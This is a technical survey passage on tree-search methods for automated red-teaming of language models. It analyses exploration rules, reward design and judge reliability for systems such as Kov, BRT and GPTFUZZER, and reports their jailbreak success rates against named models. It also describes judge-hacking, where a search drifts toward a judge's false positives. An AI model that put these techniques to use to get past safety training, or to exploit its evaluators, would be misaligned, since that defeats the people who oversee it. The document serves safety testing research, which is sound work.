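Judges that give graded scores cause a milder form of the same problem. Suppose a judge gives every polite answer about 0.2 and rarely goes above 0.3. It might score A at 0.23, B at 0.21 and C at 0.20, which keeps the same order as before but makes the gaps a tenth as large. The bonuses are unchanged, so the constant at which the choice flips also shrinks to a tenth, from 0.44 to 0.044. With a constant of 1, which is reasonable for wins and losses, the judge's scores would now have almost no effect on which prompt the search chooses.

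The effect can be strong, as in *COMPASS* (Shen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026). *COMPASS* used UCT to collect unsafe behaviour from an agent that looks up documents before answering, and then trained the agent to avoid it. The search used an exploration constant of 1.8 and 48 simulations. If two children share 48 visits and one averages 0.1 more than the other, the better child gets about 27 visits with this constant and the worse one 21, which is nearly an even split. The judge also seldom used the top of its scale. When the researchers sampled cases to check its scores, they took 50 from each of the four lower bands but could include only eight with scores of 9 or 10. Their ablation studies vary the training method, the amount of training data and the way of sampling the agent's behaviour, but not the constant, so they don't show whether 1.8 helped.

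*Scale-Adaptive Balancing of Exploration and Exploitation in Classical Planning* (Wissow and Asai, 2023) traces the difficulty to UCB1's assumption that the rewards of all options lie within the same known range. For rewards between 0 and a maximum R, the correct bonus is R·√(2 ln N / n). In planning, where a program looks for a sequence of actions that reaches a goal, the search scores each state by its estimated distance from the goal, and nobody knows the range of these estimates in advance.

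An earlier planning program dealt with this by rescaling the averages at each fork. It took the lowest and highest averages among the siblings, m and M, and replaced each average with (average − m)/(M − m). In the running example, A becomes 1, B becomes 0.33 and C stays at 0. With c = 1, the scores become 1.55, 0.95 and 1.22, so the search chooses A instead of C. The narrow-band judge's averages of 0.23, 0.21 and 0.20 give the same scores, which is the purpose of rescaling.

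Wissow and Asai point out that this is equivalent to leaving the averages alone and multiplying c by M − m. Here that means a constant of 0.30, which is below the flipping point of 0.44. Rescaling therefore amounts to setting a new constant at every fork, and it has several weaknesses:

- All siblings share the same constant, even if one always scores 0.2 and another swings between 0 and 0.8.
- The method magnifies noise. If three children differ by 0.01 only because the judge is inconsistent, the luckiest one still gets a 1 and the unluckiest a 0.
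- If all averages are equal, M − m is 0. The formula then either divides by zero or, in Wissow and Asai's version, removes every bonus and leaves the choice to the tie-breaking rule. A search that settles ties by taking the first child would go down the same path until something scored.

The UCB1-Normal2 rule gives each child a bonus of σ·√(2 ln N), where σ is the standard deviation of that child's own rewards. In planning experiments, MCTS with this rule beat MCTS with several other rules, as well as a standard method without MCTS. The rule should work well where the estimate of σ is accurate, as in planning, where the same state always gets the same score. It is poorly suited to rare failures of a language model, because a question that makes the assistant fail 2% of the time has an 82% chance of scoring ten zeros in a row, and its estimated σ and bonus would then both be 0.

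### Adding a prior

UCT treats all untried children alike. A rule called PUCT adds a *prior*, a number P for each child that expresses how promising it looks before the search has results for it. In its common form the score is

average + c·P·√N / (1 + n),

where N and n are again the visits to the parent and the child, and the priors of all siblings usually add up to 1. The bonus falls faster with the child's own visits than in UCT, roughly as 1/n instead of 1/√n, and rises faster with the parent's.

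Two sets of priors for the example show how much depends on them. With c = 1 and 20 visits to the parent:

| Priors for A, B and C | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C | Next choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.44 | 0.27 | 0.50 | C |
| 0.60, 0.35, 0.05 | 0.54 | 0.27 | 0.07 | A |

If the averages don't change, the second set of priors delays C's third visit until the parent has had about 400 visits. This saves a lot of money if the prior is right about C, but if C is the question that would have exposed the fault, the search will neglect it for most of a 500-call run.

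Good priors do help in other fields. *Tree-Structured Synergy of Large Language Models and Bayesian Optimization for Efficient CASH* (2026) uses tree search to choose a machine-learning method and its settings. In a test on ten datasets, PUCT outperformed UCT, which has no prior and can use evaluations on clearly weak branches. *PriorZero* (2026) uses a language model's preferences among actions as a prior at the root of a search that plays text adventure games. In the long game *Zork I*, a prior from a 7-billion-parameter model led to faster learning and better results than one from a 3-billion-parameter model.

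A prior from the proposer is more doubtful in a search for failures than in an adventure game, where the command that a language model rates as sensible is often the right one. The proposer assigns higher probability to more natural customer messages, which the shop's developers are most likely to have tried already. If a strange combination of circumstances triggers the fault, such a prior steers the search away from it. The prior can also count the same preference twice, because a proposer that writes the children by sampling already produces the kinds of message it rates as probable more often, and the prior then sends extra visits to them.

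Huang, Peng and colleagues avoid the proposer's preferences by taking P from the judge. The score that LLaVAShield's search gives a child is

(1 − β)·average + β·best + a·P·√N / (1 + n).

*best* is the highest score the judge has given anywhere in the branch, and P is the judge's score for the child's own conversation. Both are rescaled to run from 0 to 1. a acts as the exploration constant, and β, also between 0 and 1, sets how much weight the best result gets relative to the average.

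P is hardly a prior in the usual sense, because the target model has to reply before the judge can score the conversation. It also weakens UCT's protection for children whose early rollouts happen to score low. The judge's lowest score, 1 out of 5, rescales to P = 0, which gives a child no exploration bonus however rarely the search visits it. If the child's rollout also gets no reward, its total stays at 0, and the search will choose a sibling with any positive prior over it at every later visit. The search could therefore abandon a conversation that opens with a correct, boring answer about the refund policy, even if its third turn would have produced a promise.

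### Which constants researchers use

The most common exploration constant is √2, which makes UCT's formula the same as UCB1's. The counterfactual-recourse study, which searches for changes that would reverse an automated decision, uses √2 with UCT, and the CASH study uses it with PUCT. That justification doesn't apply to PUCT, because its exploration bonus has a different form. The survey *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (2026) lists a high PUCT constant together with 20 to 50 rollouts as typical for language-model agents. With a high constant and so few rollouts, the search has little time to concentrate on promising branches. The appendix describing LLaVAShield's search gives no values for a or β.

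The CASH study also tested other values of the constant on its ten datasets. Small values made the search settle too early, large values slowed the improvement of good candidates, and values in a middle range, including √2, worked about equally well. This is reassuring for choosing machine-learning methods, but which values work well depends on how far apart the rewards are.

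## How are new test cases proposed and tried out?

When selection reaches a node, the search must either get a new message from the proposer or return to an existing one. It must also evaluate any new message, which may take more work than writing it if the effect only appears two turns later.

### When to add a child

With an endless supply of untried children, plain UCT never tries the same one twice, as *Online algorithms for POMDPs with continuous state, action, and observation spaces* (2017) points out, while a fixed cap can leave the search stuck with a few poor openings. Progressive widening, which the flight-path study used, is a compromise: the cap starts low and rises as the search returns to the node. Couëtoux, Hoock and colleagues (2011), in *Continuous Upper Confidence Trees*, allow a node with n visits at most

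k·n^α

children, rounded up, where k is positive and α lies between 0 and 1.

| Visits to the node | k = 1, α = 0.25 | k = 1, α = 0.5 | k = 2, α = 0.5 | k = 1, α = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 10 | 2 | 4 | 7 | 6 |
| 50 | 3 | 8 | 15 | 19 |
| 100 | 4 | 10 | 20 | 32 |
| 500 | 5 | 23 | 45 | 106 |

With k = 1 and α = 0.5, the search adds a node's third child on the fifth visit and its tenth on the 82nd. On visits in between, UCT chooses among the existing children. After 500 visits, the node has 23 children, which average about 22 visits each. With α = 0.75, it would have 106 children, averaging fewer than five visits each.

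According to *A0C* (2018), Coulom introduced progressive widening in 2007, with a cap that grew as the logarithm of the number of visits. Lee and colleagues used it in their search for near-collisions because there were so many possible disturbances that the search would otherwise return to each one too rarely to judge it.

There is no known formula for choosing k and α. *Decentralized Cooperative Planning for Automated Vehicles with Continuous Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2018) recommends setting them by experiment for each application. In *BetaZero* (2023), a planning problem with three actions needed hardly any action widening, while one with 25 actions benefited from more. A chat has far more than 25 possible messages, but a tester with 500 calls can't follow up many of them, and testing different settings also uses calls.

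### Letting a new child compete with the old ones

Progressive widening uses visit counts, not rewards, to decide when to add a new opening. If the first four openings have received no reward, trying a fifth is probably a better use of the next call than retrying those four, but probably not if one of them averages 0.8.

*Wider or Deeper?* (Misaki, Inoue and colleagues, 2025) takes the rewards into account by giving every node an extra option, "generate a new child", alongside its existing children. This option has no visits of its own, so UCT can't score it. Instead, the search estimates how good a new child is likely to be from the scores of the existing ones. It then draws a random score from each option's estimated distribution and takes the option with the highest draw, a method called *Thompson sampling*. A new child's score is usually the most uncertain, which gives it a good chance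 of a high draw.

The tests of this method used programming tasks, where the search looks for a good answer instead of a failure. With GPT-4o on contest problems, it beat both independent sampling and an MCTS that always added five children at a time, for most budgets up to 128 calls per problem. With DeepSeek-V3, the methods performed about equally well until the budget passed 64 calls. The models are old now, but a tester limited to 50 calls per goal would probably gain little from a more sophisticated widening rule. These searches also had better feedback than most testers get, because running a program on sample tests shows whether it works.

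*Aligning Tree-Search Policies with Fixed Token Budgets in Test-Time Scaling of LLMs* (2026) also takes the remaining budget into account. Its search favours adding a new child where the existing ones score well or disagree. This preference fades as the tokens run out, because a branch started near the end has too few tokens left to develop. That makes sense for long conversations, but when a failure needs only one message, a new opening can still trigger it on the last call.

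### When the same reply never comes twice

The target model's replies need a cap too. Couëtoux and colleagues show why with a small game. A player starts at 0 and takes two steps, choosing each step's length, up to 1, to which the game adds a tiny random amount. The reward for each landing is 70 below 1, nothing between 1 and 1.7, and 100 beyond 1.7. The best plan is a long first step that stops short of 1, then a second step past 1.7, for a total of 170.

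A search with ordinary progressive widening settled on two safe steps for a total of 140, and it did worse with more computing time. The random amount made the first step end in a different place every time. Each place became a new node with a single visit, so the search never learned to jump from there, and the long first step looked dangerous.

A chat assistant that words its answer differently each time causes the same trouble. *Double progressive widening* adds a second cap, on the number of different replies the tree stores for each message. Once a message reaches its cap, the search reuses a stored reply, picking each in proportion to how often it has come up. With this change the search found the 170. In a chat, reusing a reply also saves a call, because the tester can resend the stored conversation and continue from there. On a more realistic problem, managing energy stocks for electricity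 production, Couëtoux and colleagues found that the second cap had disappointingly little effect.

### A proposer that repeats itself

*POLY-HOOT* notes that progressive widening determines when to sample a new action but not how to sample it. In prompt search, the proposer determines how, so the kinds of prompts it tends to produce limit any selection rule.

Suppose 99 out of 100 openings from the proposer are about gifts, sizes or late deliveries, one is about store credit, and only store credit leads to the forbidden refund. If the search uses 23 openings, the chance that none of them mentions store credit is 79% (0.99^23). Changing the exploration constant only redistributes visits among those 23. If the proposer never proposes store credit, a bigger budget won't help either.

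The convergence proof for this kind of search assumes the same condition. *Continuous Upper Confidence Trees with Polynomial Exploration* (Auger, Couëtoux and Teytaud, 2013) proves that a version of UCT with double progressive widening approaches the best choice even with infinitely many actions. The proof assumes that, for every tolerance Δ, each newly sampled action has a probability of at least min(1, θΔ^p) of being within Δ of the best, where θ and p are fixed constants. Nobody knows how to check this for a language model, and a proposer that refuses to write certain messages may well violate it.

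Even where the condition holds, the guarantee is of little practical use to a tester. For d successive decisions, the error bound shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/(10d)), so halving it for a two-turn conversation takes about a million (2^20) times as many trials. The proof also sets α to 1/17 at the root of a two-turn tree, so the search would not try a second opening message until visit 131,072. Practical searches have to widen much faster than the proof allows.

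The obvious way to avoid repeated proposals is to tell the proposer what it has already written. *VisInteract* (2026) does this in a harmless setting, where MCTS turns vague requests into charts and asks a simulated user for clarification. It describes the existing children to the proposer and requests something different. If the new proposal still repeats one, the search discards it and tries again at a deeper node. For questions to the user, the check ignores only capitals and stray spaces, so it misses paraphrases. Another approach is to keep near-duplicates but count the results of each towards the others. *Parallelization of Monte Carlo Tree Search in Continuous Domains* (2020) updates each action with the results of similar ones, weighted by their similarity. For prompts, the weights could come from embeddings, although embeddings have trouble with cases like day thirty and day thirty-one.

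*VisInteract* also gives the proposer every earlier clarification and criticism from the user, whichever branch it came from. Sharing this feedback seems to matter more than the tree. In tests with Qwen3.5-flash, the full search made charts that met every requirement for 51% of requests, compared with 38% for the best of ten independent attempts. When the researchers cleared the feedback from memory after each rollout, the tree search fell to 34%, below the independent attempts. Someone testing a chat assistant could copy the idea with little extra work by showing the proposer the replies from other branches.

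The rules for expanding the search tree can also leave gaps in what gets tested. *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas* (2026) describes a search over edits to the stack of layers inside a language model. When each edit had to be later in the stack than the previous one, 53% of the edits fell in the last third, compared with 30% for an even spread, even though every edit earned the same reward. A tester who builds prompts from edits in a fixed order may get a similar bias and mistake it for a finding about the target model.

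### Four ways to try out a new message

A Go program can play a game to its end with very little computation because it has the rules. With a chat assistant, the only way to be certain of each reply is to call the target model. Once the target model has answered the new message, the search can estimate where the conversation might lead in four ways.

| Method | Further calls to the target model | Main source of error |
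|---|---|---|
| Score the reply at once | None | Ignores what later turns would bring |
| Continue for k turns with the target model | k | Chance and poor follow-up messages |
| Estimate the value with a substitute model | None | Differences between the two models |
| Let a language model predict the next k turns | None | Wrong predictions, which add up |

Scoring the reply immediately makes sense when every node is a complete test case. Misaki and colleagues do this because each of their nodes holds a finished answer. In a conversation, however, immediate scoring gives too low a score to messages that prepare for later ones. In the invented example of the late gift, a sympathetic answer contains no promise and would get a low score, although the best follow-up then produces a promise 40% of the time.

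Continuing with the target model can reveal this, but one continuation gives only a 1 or a 0. If the true value is 0.4, a single result has a standard deviation of 0.49, and halving that requires averaging four continuations. The result also depends on which follow-up the proposer writes. LLaVAShield's search limits the computation by adding at most one exchange. *VisInteract* instead runs each attempt to its end, but it saves a call to the simulated user by giving the attempt a 0 if the chart's code doesn't run or the data come back empty. Raising its limit from 10 to 20 steps per attempt improved the success rate by about six points.

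A substitute model saves calls to the target model, but its errors don't average out. If the substitute would promise the refund 40% of the time and the shop's assistant never would, a thousand estimates still come out near 0.4. Only real replies can correct the mistake, so the search has to keep mixing some in. (Testers with access to the target model's internal activations can also train a predictor on those.)

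In the last method, a language model predicts the target model's replies, so the search can explore several turns ahead without calling the target. If each prediction is right in the respect that matters 80% of the time, and the errors are independent, three in a row are right only 51% of the time. The predictions may also hide the mistakes the tester wants to find. For example, a language model simulating a shop assistant may state the refund policy correctly where the target would get it wrong.

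### Kov: estimates from a substitute model

In *Kov*, Moss (2024) used a substitute model to search for short strings of tokens (the word fragments a language model reads) that make a model comply with requests it should refuse. The system runs one tree search inside another.

The inner search runs on Vicuna-7B, a small open model whose internals Moss could use. An existing method, greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), improves a string one replacement at a time and can get stuck in a local optimum, where no single replacement helps. The inner search looks several replacements ahead to avoid this. The outer search works on the actual target, GPT-3.5, which was a *black box*, meaning Moss could see only its replies. Each action in the outer search is a finished string from the inner search. The outer search sends the string to GPT-3.5, scores the reply, and then uses Vicuna to estimate what further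 changes might achieve. Both searches use progressive widening.

The reward is the average of the scores that OpenAI's moderation system gives the reply in eleven categories. Moss chose the average over the maximum to keep the search from switching between different kinds of harm. But a reply with the top score of 1 in one category and 0 in the others gets a reward of only 0.09, so the rewards may fall within a narrow part of the scale.

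Moss tested five requests and allowed the search 10 queries to GPT-3.5. Kov succeeded on all five, GCG on four, and the requests without any added string on three. None of the methods worked on GPT-4.

This is very little evidence that Kov is better than GCG. The bare requests already worked in three of the five cases, so there were only about two where the methods could differ, and they differed in one. If Kov's true success rate were 80%, the same as GCG's result, it would get five out of five about a third of the time. The test also had no version of Kov without Vicuna's estimates, so it can't show whether they helped the outer search. Moss did find that the inner search optimized its strings better on Vicuna than the versions without a tree did. The count of 10 queries is impressive mainly because it leaves out all the computation on Vicuna.

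The failure on GPT-4 is also hard to interpret, because the search used feedback from GPT-3.5 and Moss only tried the five finished strings on GPT-4. Newer models may be more robust to this kind of attack, as Moss plausibly suggests, but a search that used GPT-4's own replies might have done better. Zero successes in five attempts is also compatible with a true success rate of up to 45% (at the usual 95% confidence level).

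### BRT: a proposer under the name of a world model

A *world model* predicts what will happen after an action. In *Better Red Teaming via Searching with Large Language Model*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2025) describe their system, BRT, as MCTS with a language model as its world model. They claim this lets the search simulate long-term outcomes.

The paper's description of BRT's search includes no simulation that continues a conversation or predicts the target model's reply. In the expansion step, the language model writes new prompts, which become children of the current node. A judge and a reward formula then score the current node, and backpropagation carries the score up the tree. As described, BRT scores the new prompt immediately, and its world model only proposes prompts.

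It is an unusually well-prepared proposer, however. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral-7B to follow commands about style, such as to write concisely, because the search uses these commands as its actions. If the proposer ignored them, different actions would lead to much the same prompt. The training objective is

I(Y; A | X) + α·B(Y).

The first term is the *conditional mutual information* between the command A and the text Y for a given request X. It measures how much the text reveals about the command, and it is zero if the model writes the same thing regardless of the command. The second term, weighted by α, rewards diversity. B measures diversity by how few phrases the texts share and how far apart their embeddings are.

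Since the mutual information is hard to compute, Chen and colleagues maximize a lower bound on it. The model writes texts for the same request under two different commands, and training makes each text more probable under its own command than under the other. Training took only twelve steps. The loss in the published algorithm has no term for diversity, the second half of the objective, so it is unclear how diversity entered the training. Chen and colleagues do report that diversity rose along with the mutual information.

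The reward has five parts:

- a success earns 1, plus a bonus of up to 1 for its severity;
- a failed attempt costs 1;
- a node that the search hasn't visited before earns 0.1;
- a coherent prompt earns a bonus, based on the similarity between the embeddings of the prompt and the reply;
- each level of depth costs a little, typically 0.1.

It's hard to see how this reward could guide the search to a failure of the target model. The search stops at its first success, so the reward for success comes too late to guide it. Unsuccessful prompts all get the same −1 and are separated only by coherence, depth and novelty, none of which measures how close the target model came to failing. For example, a reply that refuses a refund for a pair of shoes resembles the question about as much as one that grants it. Chen and colleagues also mention a heuristic estimate of the chance of success, which might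 give partial credit to prompts that come close, but they don't specify it.

They tested BRT on HarmBench, a standard collection of requests that models should refuse. The main rivals were PAIR, in which a language model keeps revising a prompt, and TAP, which extends PAIR to a tree and prunes weak branches. The success rates on closed models, all from 2023, were:

| Target model | BRT | TAP | PAIR | Request alone |
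|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 60.0% | 55.6% | 50.0% | 16.3% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 45.1% | 45.6% | 37.5% | 9.4% |
| Claude 2.1 | 4.7% | 1.9% | 2.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini Pro | 57.6% | 54.0% | 44.1% | 11.8% |

TAP did slightly better than BRT on GPT-4 Turbo in Chen and colleagues' comparison, although they single out BRT's 45.1% there as state of the art. BRT led on the other three closed models and on five of six open models, in two cases by less than a point. On Vicuna-7B it needed fewer queries, averaging 14.1 compared with 16.8 for TAP and 20.7 for PAIR.

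They then removed parts of BRT one at a time and tested it again on Vicuna-7B:

| Version | Success rate | Average queries |
|---|---|---|
| Complete BRT | 90.0% | 14.1 |
| Without fine-tuning | 51.8% | 25.4 |
| Without the reward | 10.0% | 45.4 |
| Without MCTS | 0.0% | Not given |

Sending Vicuna-7B the plain requests, with no search, succeeded 20.0% of the time. The versions without MCTS and without the reward did worse, at 0.0% and 10.0%, so both were probably broken rather than just less effective. The 0.0% is therefore weak evidence that MCTS is essential, though Chen and colleagues take it as proof. A useful comparison would have drawn about 14 independent prompts per request from the same fine-tuned proposer and counted how often at least one worked.

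When the proposer was Mistral-7B without fine-tuning, the tree search succeeded less often than PAIR (65.6%) or TAP (67.5%) and used more queries than either. Most of BRT's advantage on this model therefore seems to come from training its proposer, though the comparison isn't exact because PAIR and TAP used their own proposers.

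## What does the search learn from each result, and can the score be trusted?

Once the judge has scored a reply, backpropagation adds a visit to every node from the new test case up to the root and moves its average towards the new reward:

new average = (old average × old visits + reward) / (old visits + 1).

In the example with three children, A averaged 0.30 over ten visits, B averaged 0.10 over eight, and C averaged 0 over two, so their parent averages 0.19 over 20. If the next question below A earns a reward of 1, A's average rises to 0.36 and the parent's rises to 0.23. B's and C's averages don't change. At a node further up with 200 visits, the same reward raises the average by at most 0.005.

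Plain UCT stores only these counts and averages. It therefore cannot distinguish ten rewards of 0.1 from one reward of 1 and nine zeros, a difference that matters a great deal to a tester.

### Average or maximum

Suppose the search has tried ten questions about gifts, and the assistant has answered each with something like "I'll see what I can do", which scores 0.4. It has also tried ten questions about store credit. Nine got a correct answer, which scores 0, and one got an outright promise, which scores 1. Gifts are the better branch if the search compares average scores (0.4 against 0.1), but store credit is better if it compares the highest score in each branch (1 against 0.4).

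If the shop counts only outright promises as failures, the gift questions haven't produced any, and the average steers the search away from the only failure it has found. But a vague answer may be close to a promise, and a slightly different question about a gift might get one. A score of 0.4 doesn't show whether changing the question could raise it to 1.

"Maximum" in tree search can mean either the highest single reward below a node, as above, or the highest average among the node's children. A game program needs the highest average because it will play only the best move it has found. The two are equal if the search has tried ten store-credit questions once each. If it has tried one question ten times and got one promise, that question's average is 0.1, and a maximum over averages gives the promise almost no weight.

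Coulom's original method moved gradually from averaging towards the value of the best move as the number of simulations grew. *Generalized Mean Estimation in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2019) gives the reason: an average underestimates a node's true value, and a maximum overestimates it. The average includes all the poor children that the search tried along the way, while the maximum favours whichever child has been luckiest. The paper's compromise is the *power mean*,

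value = (Σ (nₐ/n)·qₐ^p)^(1/p),

where n is the number of visits to the node, nₐ and qₐ are the visits and the average of child a, and p is at least 1. With p = 1 this is the ordinary average, and as p grows it approaches the value of the best child. *Graph-Based Stochastic Power-UCT* (2026) uses the same formula with discounted rewards.

If each question in the example is a separate child, gifts get 0.4 for every p. Store credit gets 0.1 for p = 1, 0.32 for p = 2 and 0.56 for p = 4, so it scores higher than gifts when p is above about 2.5. LLaVAShield's search uses a simpler mix of the average and the best score, with a weight β on the best. Under that mix, store credit scores higher than gifts when β is above one third.

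### What the tester wants to find

For a tester who needs one severe failure, the natural objective is the highest score found. *Extreme bandits* (Carpentier and Valko, 2026; first appeared in 2014) studies slot machines under this objective. A gambler's result after n plays is the largest single payout, and the *extreme regret* is the expected shortfall from what the best single machine would have given. The best machine is the one with the heaviest tail, where very large payouts are most likely. Such a machine often has a low average payout, so rules like UCB1 tend to neglect it.

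How many tries are left matters too. If gifts always score 0.4 and store credit scores 1 with probability 0.1, the expected maximum after n tries is 0.4 for gifts and 1 − 0.9^n for store credit. Store credit is the better choice from five tries onwards, and gifts are better with four or fewer. (If only a score of 1 counts as a failure, gifts are useless at any budget.)

Carpentier and Valko's algorithm estimates from each machine's results how quickly large payouts become rarer, and plays the machine whose largest payout could be highest. It doesn't carry over directly to this search because their proof requires payouts with no upper limit and a particular kind of heavy tail, whereas a judge's scores can't exceed 1.

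The choice of objective matters much less when the judge gives only 0 or 1, because the option with the highest average is also the most likely to produce at least one failure in any given number of tries. The two objectives conflict when scores are graded, as they usually are in prompt search.

A tester who wants the most frequent failure has a different problem, called *best-arm identification*. The search has to end by picking the question most likely to draw a bad promise, and the right statistic is the average over repeated tries of one question. UCB1 is still not quite the right rule, because it keeps the total loss over all tries small, while for a tester, as for a Go program, only the final choice matters. *Monte Carlo Tree Search with Boltzmann Exploration* (2024) points out that keeping total loss small fits a search whose individual actions have real-world costs.

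The measure for a final choice is *simple regret*, the expected gap between the true average of the best option and that of the option that looks best at the end. Tolpin and Shimony (2012), in *MCTS Based on Simple Regret*, argue that UCB1 returns to the current favourite too often to keep this gap small. They tested two alternatives:

- a bonus with a square root in place of the logarithm, average + √(c√N / n), which after 500 tries makes the bonus 1.9 times as large for the same c;
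- a rule that gives half the tries to the current favourite and spreads the other half at random over the remaining options.

With 32 options and 10,000 repetitions, both alternatives had lower simple regret than UCB1 across the whole range of budgets. In trees, Tolpin and Shimony used the alternatives only for the first move and kept UCB1 for deeper nodes, where the goal is to estimate values accurately. This usually beat UCT, although the square-root version did worse with few samples. *Simple Regret Optimization in Online Planning for Markov Decision Processes* (2012) later presented a search whose simple regret falls exponentially with time, while UCT's falls only at a polynomial rate.

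These schemes treat the root as special because a planner has to commit to a first move. A tester doesn't have to, but the advice to spend fewer tries on the current favourite and more on its close rivals still applies.

A tester who wants many distinct failures needs to change the reward, whether the search uses the average or the maximum. Otherwise, the first store-credit promise raises the value of its branch under both methods, and the search returns there to look for similar failures. One option is to give a reward of 0 for any failure of a kind already found, much like the capped goal described in ProbeLLM. The average then works better than the maximum. If a branch receives five rewards of 1 and then five zeros because it produces no new kinds of failure, its average falls to 0.5, while its maximum stays at 1 for the rest of the search.

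*Efficient Algorithms for Extreme Bandits* (2022) offers a less volatile alternative to the raw maximum. It splits an option's results into equal batches, takes the maximum of each batch, and uses a quantile of those maxima, such as the median. Suppose a branch has had 50 tries in five batches of ten, with a single score of 1 and 49 zeros. Four batches have a maximum of 0, so the median is 0. The single high score therefore can't steer the search toward that branch, whether it was a fluke or a real failure.

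### Credit for early turns

In plain UCT, every node on the path gets the same reward, no matter how far it is from the failure. If the assistant makes its promise in the third turn, the opening message gets as much credit as the question that led to the promise. *GPTFUZZER* reduces the rewards for long paths but still gives every node on a path the same amount.

Jao and Lampinen (2026), in *Value Probes*, let credit fade with distance. They audited models in conversations where a judge scored every turn, and defined the value of a node as

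V = r + 0.9 × (the mean, or the maximum, of V over the node's children),

where r is the judge's score at the node itself. If only the third turn scores 1 and the conversation stops there, the three turns have values of 0.81, 0.9 and 1. The opening gets credit before anything has gone wrong, though less than the turn where the failure occurs.

This formula adds up the scores from each turn, so it also rewards long runs of mediocre scores. Five turns that each score 0.4 give the opening a value of 1.64, while four clean turns followed by an outright promise give it 0.66. A tester who cares only about promises would do better to set r to 0 until one appears, or to pass back only the best score.

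Discounting the credit given to early turns cannot show whether they contributed to the failure. If every conversation opens with "Hello", the greeting gets credit for every failure the search finds, even if it had no effect. The search can learn whether an opening helps only by comparing it with other openings, which is one reason to try several continuations of each.

Shen and colleagues use the final result mainly to find the step that caused it. In COMPASS, a language model, DeepSeek-V3.2, scores each step of the agent's document search for how likely it is to lead to an unsafe answer. This score replaces the average reward in the UCT formula, so it guides the tree search. A judge then scores the agent's finished answer, and backpropagation labels each earlier step with the average judge score of the completed runs that passed through it.

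Suppose the shop's assistant first looks up the refund policy and then the exceptions for loyal customers. If three of ten runs through the policy lookup end in a bad promise, that step's label is 0.3. If four of those runs go on to look up the exceptions and three of the four end in a bad promise, the label for the exceptions lookup is 0.75. Shen and colleagues take a run that ended badly and find the first step with a label of at least 0.7, which here is the exceptions lookup. They then train the agent to prefer a safer action at that step, at the next step and in the final answer. The method needs several runs per step, because a step with only one completed run just gets that run's score as its label.

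They also add steps from runs that ended safely, and so have a low final label, if DeepSeek-V3.2 scored those steps at 0.7 or more. The model's score is the only evidence for including these steps, since nothing bad happened.

To measure the benefit of step scores, Shen and colleagues compared agents trained on data from COMPASS, which uses step scores, from an ordinary MCTS, and from unguided runs. Averaged over three collections of unsafe requests, the COMPASS agent gave harmful answers 18.0% of the time, compared with 21.3% for ordinary MCTS and 28.1% for unguided runs. Collecting the data took 15.7 GPU hours with COMPASS and 23.8 with ordinary MCTS. The reduction in harmful answers relative to ordinary MCTS came almost entirely from one collection, where the rate fell from 33.4% to 23.2%, and on another the ordinary MCTS agent did slightly better. These rates describe the agents after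 training, so they don't show directly which search found more failures.

### An experiment with means and maxima

Jao and Lampinen compared the mean and maximum versions of their formula. For each behaviour, they trained *probes*, linear formulas that predict a node's value from the target model's internal activations. They trained one kind of probe to predict values from the mean version and the other to predict values from the maximum version. They then used each kind to choose which conversations to continue in a beam search, which keeps a fixed number of the best nodes at each depth and discards the rest. The target models were three sizes of Gemma 3, and the outcome measure was the highest judge score in an audit, averaged over 18 behaviours with ten audits each.

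| Target model | Probe trained on means | Probe trained on maxima | Difference, with 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.81 | 0.85 | +0.04 ± 0.03 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.79 | 0.80 | +0.01 ± 0.03 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.81 | 0.80 | −0.01 ± 0.03 |

Only the smallest model shows a difference, and that difference is small. Jao and Lampinen offer three possible reasons. Each node had only two candidate continuations, so the mean and the maximum were always close. A linear formula may be unable to represent the difference even if the activations contain it. Both targets also add up the judge's errors over several turns, which may hide a small effect.

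The number of continuations seems to matter. If scores were spread evenly between 0 and 1, the better of two would average 0.67 and the best of ten 0.91, while the mean would be 0.5 in both cases. A search with ten openings might therefore show a clear difference where this one didn't. The experiment also compares training targets for a beam search, which doesn't backpropagate anything while it runs. Jao and Lampinen note that the averaging in UCT corresponds to the mean target, but leave testing with MCTS to future work.

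### How many of the finds are real?

All these rules assume that a high score means a failure. *GPTFUZZER* reports a 2023 test of one judge, a small language model (RoBERTa) trained on ChatGPT replies that the researchers had labelled by hand. On 1,540 further replies, it caught 94.1% of the failures and wrongly flagged 2.7% of the harmless replies. GPT-4 did worse in the same role, catching 92.5% of the failures and wrongly flagging 8.2% of the harmless replies.

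Suppose the shop assistant makes a forbidden promise in 0.2% of its replies, so that 500 queries produce one on average. The judge catches 0.94 of a failure, and it wrongly flags 2.7% of the other 499 replies, about 13.5. Only one flagged reply in fifteen is a failure. In general, if p is the true failure rate, the share of flagged replies that are failures is

0.941p / (0.941p + 0.027(1 − p)).

| True failure rate | Failures caught in 500 queries | False alarms | Share of flags that are failures |
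|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 0.9 | 13.5 | 7% |
| 1% | 4.7 | 13.4 | 26% |
| 2.8% | 13.2 | 13.2 | 50% |
| 10% | 47.1 | 12.2 | 79% |

The number of false alarms barely changes from row to row, so false alarms outnumber failures when the failure rate is below about 2.8%. The failure rate in *GPTFUZZER*'s validation set was much higher, because the judge's overall accuracy of 96.2% implies that more than a third of the replies in that set were failures.

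The validation also tested the judge on easier cases than the search does. The 1,540 replies came from 77 human-written prompts, each combined with 20 questions. The judge had seen the prompts in training, but not the questions. During the search, it scores replies to prompts that a language model has rewritten many times, and its error rate on those may be quite different.

### Why the search drifts towards the judge's mistakes

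If one query in 500 causes a failure, then at the error rates above, the first reward a search receives is about 14 times as likely to come from a false alarm as from a real failure. The search then goes back to the branch that produced the reward.

Judges tend to repeat the same mistakes, so false alarms can keep drawing the search back to the same branch. If false alarms were random, the harm would be temporary, because further visits to the branch would mostly score 0 and the search would move on. Suppose the judge wrongly flags 20% of the replies that refuse a refund and then explain sympathetically how refunds work. A branch of questions that attract such replies has an average reward of 0.2, a hundred times the true failure rate. UCT would correctly favor that branch based on the rewards it receives, and a larger budget would strengthen that preference.

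*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) uses the term *judge-hacking* for attacks that exploit such errors. An attack can do this by optimizing its prompts for high judge scores or by generating so many candidates that false positives accumulate. Tree search does both, even if nobody intends it to. The paper also describes research in which judges gave more weight to style, such as politeness and formatting, than to whether the content was correct or safe. A search can discover such a preference by trial and error.

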